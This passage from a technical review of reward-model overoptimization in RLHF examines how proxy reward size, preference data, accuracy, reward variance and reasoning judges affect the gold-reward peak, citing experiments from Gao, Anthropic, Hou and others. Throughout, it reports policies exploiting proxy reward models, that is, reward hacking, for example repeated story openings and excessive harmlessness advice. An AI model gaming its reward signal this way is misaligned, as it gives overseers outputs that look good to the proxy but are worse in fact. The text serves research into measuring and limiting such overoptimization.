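| Measured, 0.6 billion | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Measured, 4 billion | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Exactly on the saturating curve | 0.970 | 0.956 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The smallest proxy nearly follows the law. The largest falls between the law and the saturating curve. Random scatter alone probably doesn't explain this, since it would lower all four values by only a few hundredths. The peaks of the 4-billion-parameter proxy apparently rose quickly at first and then slowed more than $\sqrt{\log M}$ growth would. If so, the law overestimates the gain from more data for a large reward model.

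One explanation is that a larger pretrained model needs fewer comparisons to learn most of what it can. Another is the shape of the gold reward distribution. For the four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The best responses are then closer to the average than they would be under a normal distribution, so harder selection gains less.

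The limit on n could have the same effect. The best-of-n curves end at n = 8,192, where even a perfect proxy could gain only about 3.8 standard deviations if rewards were normally distributed. If a proxy would peak beyond that point, its recorded peak is just its height at n = 8,192, which flattens the curve of peak height against comparisons where the candidate laws differ. Aouad and colleagues plot full best-of-n curves for four amounts of data, but only for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, for which the limit should matter least. Publishing the n at which each proxy peaked would show how many of the recorded heights are really peaks.

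Measurements near the edge are also noisier. At n = 8,192, each pool contains only one group of that size, so the average depends on a single response for each of the 128 prompts.

### More comparisons also meant more prompts and more training

The experiment increased $M$ only by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so it cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied questions. A developer who collects another 300,000 comparisons on the same 1,000 prompts may gain less than the law predicts. A developer who already has one comparison on each of many prompts starts at a different point on the curve, or perhaps follows a different curve.

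The amount of training grew with the number of comparisons, from one update to 500. The ten reward models in each setting appear to be checkpoints from one run, since they share an initialization, a constant learning rate and a fixed order of data. Part of the measured law could therefore reflect additional training rather than additional comparisons. Gao and colleagues checked for this by repeating a small dataset for several passes, and a similar control here would show how much of the peak's growth comes from new comparisons. Checkpoints from one run also tend to form a smooth curve, so a high $R^2$ is weaker evidence for the law than it would be with ten separately trained models.

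### The theorem does not explain the measured growth

Applied literally, the theoretical model predicts no gain in this experiment because it assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. Every test response answered a prompt that was not in the reward model's training data.

A second mismatch is that the theorem predicts growth only with many comparisons among the same responses, but the researchers used each response in only one comparison. If rewards are independent, the data could show only whether a response had won its pair. All winners would then have the same expected reward, 0.56 standard deviations above average, however many pairs the dataset contained.

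Real reward models improve with $M$ because what they learn from one answer helps them judge others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their own model rules this out by assuming independent rewards. They partly address this by grouping outcomes into known categories, with equal rewards within a category and independent rewards across categories, and show that a similar bound still holds. Aouad and colleagues' argument could be adapted similarly, so that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ kinds of response. Comparisons between different answers would then combine into a ranking of kinds. But real answers are similar to varying degrees, and nobody has shown that such similarity must lead to $\sqrt{\log M}$.

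The measured curve is therefore best treated as an empirical regularity that happens to match the theorem's form. Aouad and colleagues tested it on fixed pools of responses from one policy, with labels from one gold model, and they propose testing it next with human preferences and actual policy training. The test with policy training matters most for the rule about KL budgets, because PPO can produce responses that the initial policy would almost never write and that no pool of 8,192 samples would contain.

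## Trading parameters against data, and whether validation loss predicts the peak

A developer can often choose between a small reward model trained on many comparisons and a large one trained on few. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. If this is right, a developer can compare the options by their validation loss on held-out comparisons and skip the compute-intensive step of optimizing a policy against each one.

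### Evidence that equal loss means equal robustness

To test the hypothesis, the researchers used the best-of-n experiments in which they varied size and data together. They plotted each reward model's validation loss against its gold reward at n = 1,000. Most points are averages over several random seeds. They describe the result as "weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

The reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons hardly test the hypothesis, because models that have learned almost nothing will perform alike. Only the points at clearly lower losses are informative.

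The test also uses a single value of n, and two reward models can produce the same gold reward at that n but peak at different heights. Suppose one has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and the other has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.118$. Under the best-of-n formula, both increase gold reward by 1.25 at n = 1,000. The first is almost at its peak, while the second is still rising towards a peak of 1.36. At n = 60,000, the second model's gold reward is 16% higher than the first's.

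Gao and colleagues also plotted the maximum gold reward for every combination of reward model size and data. This plot addresses the peak more directly, because it shows which combinations reach the same maximum. They did not estimate how much data can substitute for a given increase in parameters, and their other results suggest that no single rate would fit. Extra size barely helped below the threshold, while above it larger models generally improved faster as data increased, so the value of extra comparisons depends on the reward model's size.

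Equal validation losses also may not guarantee equal peaks, because validation loss is an average over ordinary pairs, while best-of-n depends on the few responses that score highest. Suppose 0.1% of the policy's responses are bad in some unusual way. One reward model scores them 3 points below whatever they are compared with, and another scores them 3 points above. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the two losses differ by only 0.006. But with 1,000 samples, the second model would pick one of the bad responses 63% of the time.

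Real reward models seem to be less reliable among high-scoring responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The paper suggests this happens because the training data contains few very good responses, telling such responses apart takes more ability, and their scores are close together.

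### Exchange rates measured on human comparisons

Gao and colleagues' labels came from a gold model. Two other studies measured how accuracy on held-out human comparisons changes with both size and data. The Anthropic study trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on conversations in which people chose the more helpful reply. Anthropic's researchers found that accuracy roughly followed

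$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons.

They don't give the logarithm's base with the formula, but elsewhere in the paper they write $\log(64) \approx 4.2$, which is a natural logarithm. Doubling a quantity therefore adds 0.693 times its coefficient. Doubling the parameters adds about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the comparisons adds about 1.0. With base 10, both gains would be less than half as large, but their ratio would be the same.

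By this formula, doubling the data raises accuracy as much as multiplying the parameters by $2^{15/7}$, or about 4.4. A 52-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 comparisons and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 should both reach about 69.5% accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues found the opposite ranking for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. The next table treats these figures as percentage points.

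| Change | Helpful conversations (Anthropic) | Reddit summaries (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the comparisons | +1.0 points | +1.1 points |
| Twice the parameters | +0.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Increase in data worth as much as twice the parameters | 1.4 times | 3.1 times |

The studies nearly agree about data. They disagree by a factor of almost four about size.

### Why the value of size differs

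The task probably explains much of the disagreement, because the simple pattern did not hold when Anthropic's researchers also trained their own models on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. Instead, accuracy changed fairly sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The researchers speculate that this is related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries, and they warn that such behavior makes simple scaling predictions difficult.

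The model sizes in Stiennon and colleagues' study span this sharp change. Their average gain of 1.8 points per doubling may therefore combine a large jump in the middle with smaller gains on either side. A developer who moves from 7 to 14 billion parameters could gain much less than 1.8 points.

Judging a summary also takes careful reading, which larger pretrained models do better. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and their 6.7-billion-parameter model 97.2%, with less than half as many errors. On news articles, which neither model had seen in reward training, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time and the smaller one 62.4%. That is a gain of about 1.7 points per doubling of model size, close to the rate on Reddit posts. Perhaps a small model can more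 easily detect what makes people prefer one helpful reply to another, but neither study tested this.

Label noise is a less likely explanation. If a fraction $q$ of the test labels are wrong at random, every true gain in accuracy shrinks by the same factor, $1-2q$. Such noise could make both of Anthropic's rates look smaller, but it could not make data look more valuable than size.

The two studies also counted data differently. Anthropic's reward models had already trained on preference data from public websites, which $D$ does not include. The researchers usually trained for a single pass and estimated the effect of data from the learning curve, so more comparisons also meant more updates. A developer who starts from an ordinary language model, or trains for several passes, may find a different trade-off between parameters and data.

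Both rates apply to accuracy. Anthropic's researchers tested how robust reward models of different sizes were under reinforcement learning, but did not repeat the test for different amounts of data. The rates can guide a choice about the gold-reward peak only if accuracy predicts the result of optimization.

### How well accuracy predicts best-of-n

In the simplest case, accuracy is all a developer needs to know about best-of-n. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Then the proxy ranks a random pair correctly with probability

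$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

and best-of-n achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the gain that it would achieve with the gold reward itself. An accuracy of 65% gives 45% of that gain at every n, and an accuracy of 75% gives 71%. With normal noise like this, there is no peak.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) checked how closely real reward models follow such a rule. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the proxy and divided its gain in gold reward by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

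Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n, so it explained a little over half of the variation. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different gains. Wen and colleagues also calculated how much overoptimization to expect at each accuracy if rewards and noise were normally distributed, and found that reward models with similar accuracy overoptimized quite differently.

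Their reward models were all the same size and differed only in how many labels were wrong. The correlation might be weaker among models that reach the same accuracy through different combinations of size and data, the case that matters for the equal-loss hypothesis. The 90 pairs also all come from the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 separate experiments would.

Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted best-of-n results on mathematics better (correlation 0.61) than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.29). For the same labelling budget, Wen and colleagues got better predictions by comparing more responses to each prompt than by using more prompts with only two responses each.

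Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, because it selects the best of the n responses even if it scores them almost identically. This guarantee does not extend to reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy predicted PPO results less well than best-of-n results. Its correlation with PPO results was 0.64, so it explained about 41% of the variation. They find the difference unsurprising because best-of-n stays closer to the initial policy.

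The most useful test pairs also differed between the methods. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best on pairs that matched a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, it did so on pairs that matched a very good response with a middling one. PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to tell excellent responses from ordinary ones. A validation set of mostly ordinary pairs may therefore predict the reinforcement-learning peak poorly.

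Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models scored relevance, factuality or completeness, and they varied accuracy by training each reward model for different numbers of steps. For relevance, this gave accuracies from 49% to 69%. Independent reward models judged the policies' answers.

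Selection could produce some of this apparent paradox, because many checkpoints are moderately accurate and only one is the most accurate. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the most accurate one would rank first by chance only one time in ten. The independent judges were also only about 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best reward models used for training. Chen and colleagues stopped training when the policy's KL divergence passed a threshold, so their results do not show the whole gold-reward curve. They used one reward model architecture at one size.

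Razin and colleagues give one reason an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its score is above the average for that prompt. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the policy receives almost no signal, even if the model ranks those responses correctly. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses, and prove that the training time needed for a fixed gain in reward grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

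The researchers tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The sixth proxy was the gold reward with its scores compressed but their order unchanged. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

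| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy, measured on both kinds of response, predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

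These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one has a large effect on them. Among the five that learned from comparisons, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation with accuracy depends on which reward models one includes. The table better supports a simpler lesson, that validating only on UltraFeedback can mislead a developer. The proxy with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, which such a developer would have ranked first, had the lowest accuracy of the five on responses from the policy it was supposed to train.

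Reward variance also explains only part of Chen and colleagues' result. For relevance and completeness, their best reward models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones did, but for factuality they gave less variable rewards.

These results don't show that a less accurate reward model has a higher gold-reward peak, because Razin and colleagues measured progress per pass over the prompts, and reward variance affects how fast the policy moves. In longer runs, gold reward leveled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy than when it was trained on the gold reward itself, and with a proxy it could fall. Accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Accuracy therefore still seems to raise the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence, while variance determines how far the policy moves in a run of fixed length.

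Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised gold reward most differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but its errors kept those gains from carrying over to gold reward.

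### Dividing a fixed budget

The exchange rates give a rule for maximizing accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises as $a\log P + b\log D$, and the costs of parameters and comparisons are proportional to $P$ and $D$. If the developer spends $S_P$ on parameters and $S_D$ on comparisons, the last dollar spent on parameters adds accuracy in proportion to $a/S_P$, and the last dollar spent on comparisons adds it in proportion to $b/S_D$. The best split makes these equal, so the developer should divide spending between parameters and comparisons in the ratio $a:b$.

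| Source of the rates | Share spent on parameters | Share spent on comparisons | Accuracy lost by splitting evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful conversations | 32% | 68% | 0.15 points |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | 62% | 38% | 0.12 points |

The two studies disagree on whether to prioritize parameters or data, but an even split performs almost as well as the recommended one in both. A developer who doesn't know which study's task is closer to theirs can safely avoid both extremes, at least within the range of model sizes and datasets that the studies covered.

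Collecting more preference data is relatively attractive when the reward model will score many responses, and using a larger model is attractive when expert labels are expensive. A developer who downloads a larger pretrained model pays nothing for its pretraining, but pays to run it on every response it scores. With best-of-n at n = 1,000, doubling the reward model's size roughly doubles the cost of scoring a thousand responses for every prompt, whereas the developer buys each preference comparison only once.

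Instead of relying on the published rates, a developer can run a small pilot with two sizes of reward model, one twice as large as the other. Training each size on half and on all of the available comparisons shows whether doubling the size or doubling the data helps more on the developer's task. For best-of-n, it is reasonable to filter the reward models first by accuracy on prompts like those the policy will receive, then compare the responses they select at the planned n. For reinforcement learning, the developer also needs to check accuracy and the spread of scores on the policy's own responses, and to compare runs at equal KL divergence as well as equal numbers of steps.

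We don't know whether the same exchange rate between parameters and data applies to the gold-reward peak. If larger reward models are better mainly on unfamiliar responses, their advantage could be greater at the peak than in validation accuracy. New comparisons could also help more at the peak than in validation accuracy if they cover responses that the old ones missed. A direct test would train a small reward model on much data and a large one on little so that their validation losses were equal, then optimize against each until gold reward passed its peak.

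## Reward models with tens of billions of parameters

Gao and colleagues fitted coefficients for reward models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the data law that Aouad and colleagues proposed covers models with up to 4 billion. Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model in 2022, and WorldPM's largest has 72 billion. Nobody appears to have published gold-reward curves for a proxy with more than 14 billion parameters, so the evidence about larger ones is indirect.

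### Gold ratings up to 14 billion parameters

The 14-billion-parameter proxy comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026. Its generative reward models write a verdict on two responses instead of scoring each one. The policy learns through online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it writes two stories for a prompt, the reward model picks one, and an update makes the chosen story more likely and the rejected one less likely.

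The researchers kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge from the same Qwen3 family supplied the labels. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories and matched 79% of held-out votes.

The next table shows the highest gold rating the policy reached with three of the judges that give a verdict without writing their reasoning. Ratings are on the Elo scale used in chess.

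| Judge size | Peak gold rating | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1,488 | 420 |
| 8 billion | 1,549 | 460 |
| 14 billion | 1,719 | 430 |

The 170-point gap between the last two rows means that the gold judge would prefer the better policy's story about 73% of the time. Enlarging the judge therefore helped even when it was already larger than the policy. Enlarging the policy helped about as much, since an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 1,736.

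These ratings cover only about 460 steps. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge had its highest rating at the end, so it may not have peaked, and its gap to the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge could be smaller with longer training. Each row comes from a single training run. The surviving KL measurements had been smoothed or otherwise processed, and some are negative, so the results cannot show whether larger judges move the peak to a greater KL distance.

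The gold ratings also don't capture repetition across prompts, which readers would notice. When the judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at the peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, which aims to improve reward models by adding a separate pretraining stage for reward modelling before the usual fine-tuning. Its two main reward models have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Comparing either one with a larger conventional reward model would mix the effect of size with that of the extra stage.

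### Training on one half of the data, checking with the other

The largest reward models tested for overoptimization with human labels are Anthropic's. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split its human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. It then used PPO to train policies against a reward model from one half (the training model) and scored the policies with a reward model from the other half (the checking model). If a policy exploits errors that only the training model has, its score from the training model should rise above its score from the checking model.

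The researchers did this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two experiments. In one, they trained every policy against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. They scored every policy with checking models of all seven sizes.

In the example the researchers highlight, the two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training model's score was higher. The scores eventually diverged in every case, and the researchers concluded that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones.

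That conclusion is hard to attribute to reward model size in either experiment, because the first kept the training reward model at 52 billion parameters and the second enlarged the policy along with the reward model. Gao and colleagues note that the second experiment differs in this way from their own, which kept the policy's size fixed.

Comparing the two experiments shows the effect of reward model size more clearly, because a small policy trained against the 52-billion-parameter model in one and a small model in the other, with no other difference. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter checking model. This is the same rise and fall found in the gold-reward experiments, but here the preference labels came from people.

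Three limitations make these results less certain. The reward model used for checking was as large as the bigger of the two used for training, so it probably shared more errors with that one. Some runs ended early because they became unstable, and smaller policies were harder to keep stable. Nearly all the comparisons used responses from 52-billion-parameter language models, so responses from the small policies were unlike the data that each reward model was trained on.

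The researchers also note that the larger the checking model, the more its score increased from the smallest policy to the largest. This suggests that larger reward models are better at telling good policies from bad ones, but it does not show how reliable they remain when a policy is optimized against them.

### What the two halves have in common

Anthropic's researchers say the experiments are not conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. For example, if labellers tend to prefer confident answers, each model will learn that preference from its half of the data, and the checking model will reward a policy for exploiting it.

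Errors shared by the reward model used for training and the one used for checking can also exaggerate the benefit of size. Suppose each model's score for a response is the sum of the true reward, an error common to both models and an error specific to that model, all independent and normally distributed. The policy's gain in the training model's score then divides among the true reward, the shared error and the training model's specific error in proportion to their variances. Comparing the two models' scores reveals only the part that comes from the training model's specific error.

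If the true reward has a variance of 1 and each of the errors has a variance of 0.25, 33% of the training model's gain is spurious, but the checking score falls short by only 17% of the gain. If a larger model cuts the specific error's variance to 0.05 and leaves the shared error unchanged, the shortfall drops to 4%, while the spurious part drops only to 23%. The larger model is better, but by much less than the test suggests.

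The length limit may have hidden another weakness, a reward model's preference for long answers. In these experiments the policy could write at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, per response, which left little room to exploit such a preference. Anthropic allowed 128 tokens in its other training runs.

The same study gives evidence that a 52-billion-parameter reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. In earlier runs, many policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The researchers think these policies were overoptimized for harmlessness but could still improve in helpfulness.

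Training a 52-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size pushed the policy's harmlessness scores into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples. Its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. Performance can therefore peak at different points for different kinds of prompt, and a single curve averages over these differences.

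### Nine billion parameters against 32 billion

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained 9-billion-parameter policies against reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. For each prompt, the policy wrote several responses, and the reward model scored them all.

The table gives their PPO results on mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K), difficult science questions (GPQA), programming tasks (LiveCodeBench) and multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU).

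| Reward model | Samples per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

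With four samples per prompt, the larger reward model raised the average by 1.2 points more than the smaller one. With 16 samples, its advantage was 0.6 points. Taking four times as many samples with the smaller model thus gave more than half the benefit of switching to the larger one.

The larger reward model's advantage is small, but it also appeared with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response with others for the same prompt. Under GRPO, the advantage was 1.6 points with four samples and 0.8 with 16. All four comparisons favor the larger reward model, but they are not independent because they use the same two reward models.

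On AlignBench, however, which tests general chat in Chinese, policies trained against the smaller reward model did clearly better when the reasoning questions were excluded. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger reward models may not learn human preferences better, and that the larger one here may have fitted noise in the preference labels.

The reward models learned from correctness labels for mathematics and code, and from preference comparisons for general chat. The larger reward model helped on tasks where most of the relevant training data consisted of correctness labels, but did worse on the one test aimed at general preferences. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that enlarging a reward model from 9 to 32 billion parameters helps it make better use of comparisons.

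### Why these benchmark scores are not a gold-reward curve

The table of PPO results gives one score per run rather than a curve over KL divergence, so it does not show how far each policy had moved, or whether it was still improving or already past its peak. The difference between the two reward models at equal KL divergence could be larger or smaller than 1.2 points.

The benchmarks also measure something different from the reward. A policy could become much better at chat without improving on MMLU, which depends mostly on what a model learned in pretraining. MMLU scores fell slightly in all four PPO runs, and fell most with the larger reward model. A gold model's scores would reflect this loss only if the lost knowledge affected the responses it scored.

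Hou and colleagues found that scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly during training and then leveled off, while the training reward kept rising. This resembles the top of a gold-reward curve, but they averaged the results over runs with different reward model sizes, so the plots do not show a separate peak for each size.

Their best-of-n tests come closer to measuring overoptimization, because on problems with known answers the answer key can serve as the gold standard in place of a gold model. Performance improved with reward model size and usually with n, but in some cases on GPQA and LiveCodeBench it fell as n increased. On GPQA, one version of the 9-billion-parameter reward model, trained to check the steps of mathematical solutions, made the selected answers worse. The 32-billion-parameter version did not have this problem to the same degree. GPQA lay outside the data used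 to teach step-checking, so this result fits with larger reward models failing less on unfamiliar responses.

A rise up to n = 64 is weak evidence against a later peak. The distance at n = 64 is 1.78, and the best-of-n formula puts the peak within that distance only if $\alpha/\beta$ is below about 3.6.

PPO also improved the policies much less than best-of-n did with the same reward models, so PPO training does not give the policy the full benefit of a better reward model. Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

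### More parameters or more computation per verdict

With a generative reward model, a developer can use extra computation to let a smaller model reason before judging, or to combine several of its judgments, instead of using a larger model. DeepSeek-GRM, which *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* places in this line of work, does both. It writes principles and critiques for the responses, then aggregates several judgments.

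The computation needed for one verdict grows roughly in proportion to the judge's size and the amount of text it processes. A 4-billion-parameter judge can give three or four verdicts with the computation a 14-billion-parameter judge needs for one. Alternatively, if the two stories together have 3,000 tokens, the smaller judge can write about 7,500 tokens of reasoning before it uses as much computation as the larger judge needs to answer immediately. In practice the smaller judge would take longer, because a model reads text faster than it writes it.

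Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones, which are the ones a policy can learn to exploit. If a judge picks the better response in a given pair 70% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 84% of the time. If it picks the better response only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

In the story-writing experiment, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than direct judges did at every size. Majority votes over 5 or 16 verdicts raised accuracy modestly. But when the researchers used single verdicts to train policies, direct judges led to the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average advantage of 126 Elo points across all eight.

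| Judge size | Peak with direct verdicts | Peak with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,549 | 1,507 |
| 14 billion | 1,719 | 1,451 |

The best policy trained with a reasoning judge scored only 19 points higher than the policy trained with a direct judge half the size, which reached 1,488. Among reasoning judges, going from 8 to 14 billion parameters did not help.

In one run, the policy clearly overoptimized against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971. These ratings come from a separate set of matches, so they cannot be compared with the ones in the table.

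This doesn't prove that reasoning makes a reward model less robust. The researchers trained the direct judges to reproduce the gold verdicts but used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning judges, so the two groups differed in more than whether they reasoned. The gold judge also gave its verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared more tendencies with the direct judges.

A small check with another model supports this doubt. A 235-billion-parameter judge compared stories from the two kinds of run and picked the one from the run with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. It picked that story in 17 of 40 cases when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. These samples are too small to confirm a difference between the two sizes.

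More computation per judgment can make a reward model more accurate, but accuracy on ordinary preference pairs does not reliably predict a policy's peak gold reward. In one test, an earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. No experiment has yet compared larger reward models with reasoning ones at equal computation while measuring the whole gold-reward curve.

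### Why the logarithmic trend has to bend

Without measurements on larger proxies, a developer might try to extend the logarithmic trend in $\beta$ that Gao and colleagues found, although $\beta$ would eventually reach zero. If $\beta_1$ is its value at 3 million parameters and $\beta_2$ its value at 3 billion, that happens at

$$P_0 = 3\times10^9 \times 10^{\,3\beta_2/(\beta_1-\beta_2)}.$$

The reward model size at which $\beta$ would reach zero depends heavily on how steeply $\beta$ falls. If it fell by a quarter over the measured range, it would reach zero at $3\times10^{18}$ parameters, a model too large for anyone to build. If it fell by half, it would reach zero at 3 trillion parameters, and if it fell by three quarters, at 30 billion.

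Beyond that size, $\beta$ would be negative and gold reward would grow faster than in proportion to $d$. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, gold reward cannot exceed $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$, even with a perfect reward model. The best-of-n curve $d(\alpha+|\beta|d)$ would exceed this limit once $d$ passed $(\sqrt2\,\sigma-\alpha)/|\beta|$. The trend must therefore bend before $\beta$ gets far below zero, or the formula must stop applying.

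The predictions can become absurd well before that. If $\alpha = 0.6$ for reinforcement learning and $\beta$ falls from 0.24 at 3 million parameters to 0.12 at 3 billion, extending the line gives $\beta = 0.08$ at 30 billion. The formula then predicts that gold reward peaks 53 standard deviations above its starting point, at a divergence of about 440,000 nats.

The bend probably starts earlier, because preference data is also a limit. The original proxies were all trained on 90,000 comparisons. Many scoring rules fit the labels on those pairs but score unusual responses differently, and adding parameters isn't enough to determine which rule is right. Pretraining may favor better rules in larger models, but some errors are likely to remain at any size.

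A bend could easily go unnoticed in the existing data. The next table extends the invented example from the discussion of model size, in which $\beta$ falls by 0.02 with each tenfold increase in parameters. The alternative is

$$\beta = 0.12 + 0.12\left(\frac{P}{3\times10^6}\right)^{-0.1},$$

which never falls below 0.12.

| Parameters | $\beta$, straight line | Peak height | $\beta$, leveling off | Peak height |
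|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.240 | 1.08 | 0.240 | 1.08 |
| 3 billion | 0.180 | 1.86 | 0.180 | 1.85 |
| 30 billion | 0.160 | 2.50 | 0.168 | 2.21 |
| 300 billion | 0.140 | 3.74 | 0.158 | 2.59 |

At the earlier example's four sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the two versions of $\beta$ differ by at most 0.005, which would be hard to see on a plot. At 300 billion parameters, the straight line predicts about 75% more improvement over the smallest model's peak height than the curve that levels off does. Both versions predict a higher peak for a larger reward model, but they imply different amounts worth spending on one.

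### Keeping the gold model well ahead of the proxy

Errors shared with the gold model would become a bigger problem in a sweep with larger proxies. A large enough proxy trained on enough labels could learn to copy the gold model, including its mistakes, so even a measured $\beta$ of zero would not show that the proxy was reliable.

Researchers often reduce this risk by making the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and cites the difference in size as a reason for using the gold model in place of human labellers.

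| Study | Largest proxy | Gold model | Gold size divided by proxy size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 billion | 6 billion | 2 |
| Coste and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 5 |
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | 160 million | 7 billion | 44 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 4 billion | 70 billion | 18 |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 14 billion | 32 billion | 2.3 |

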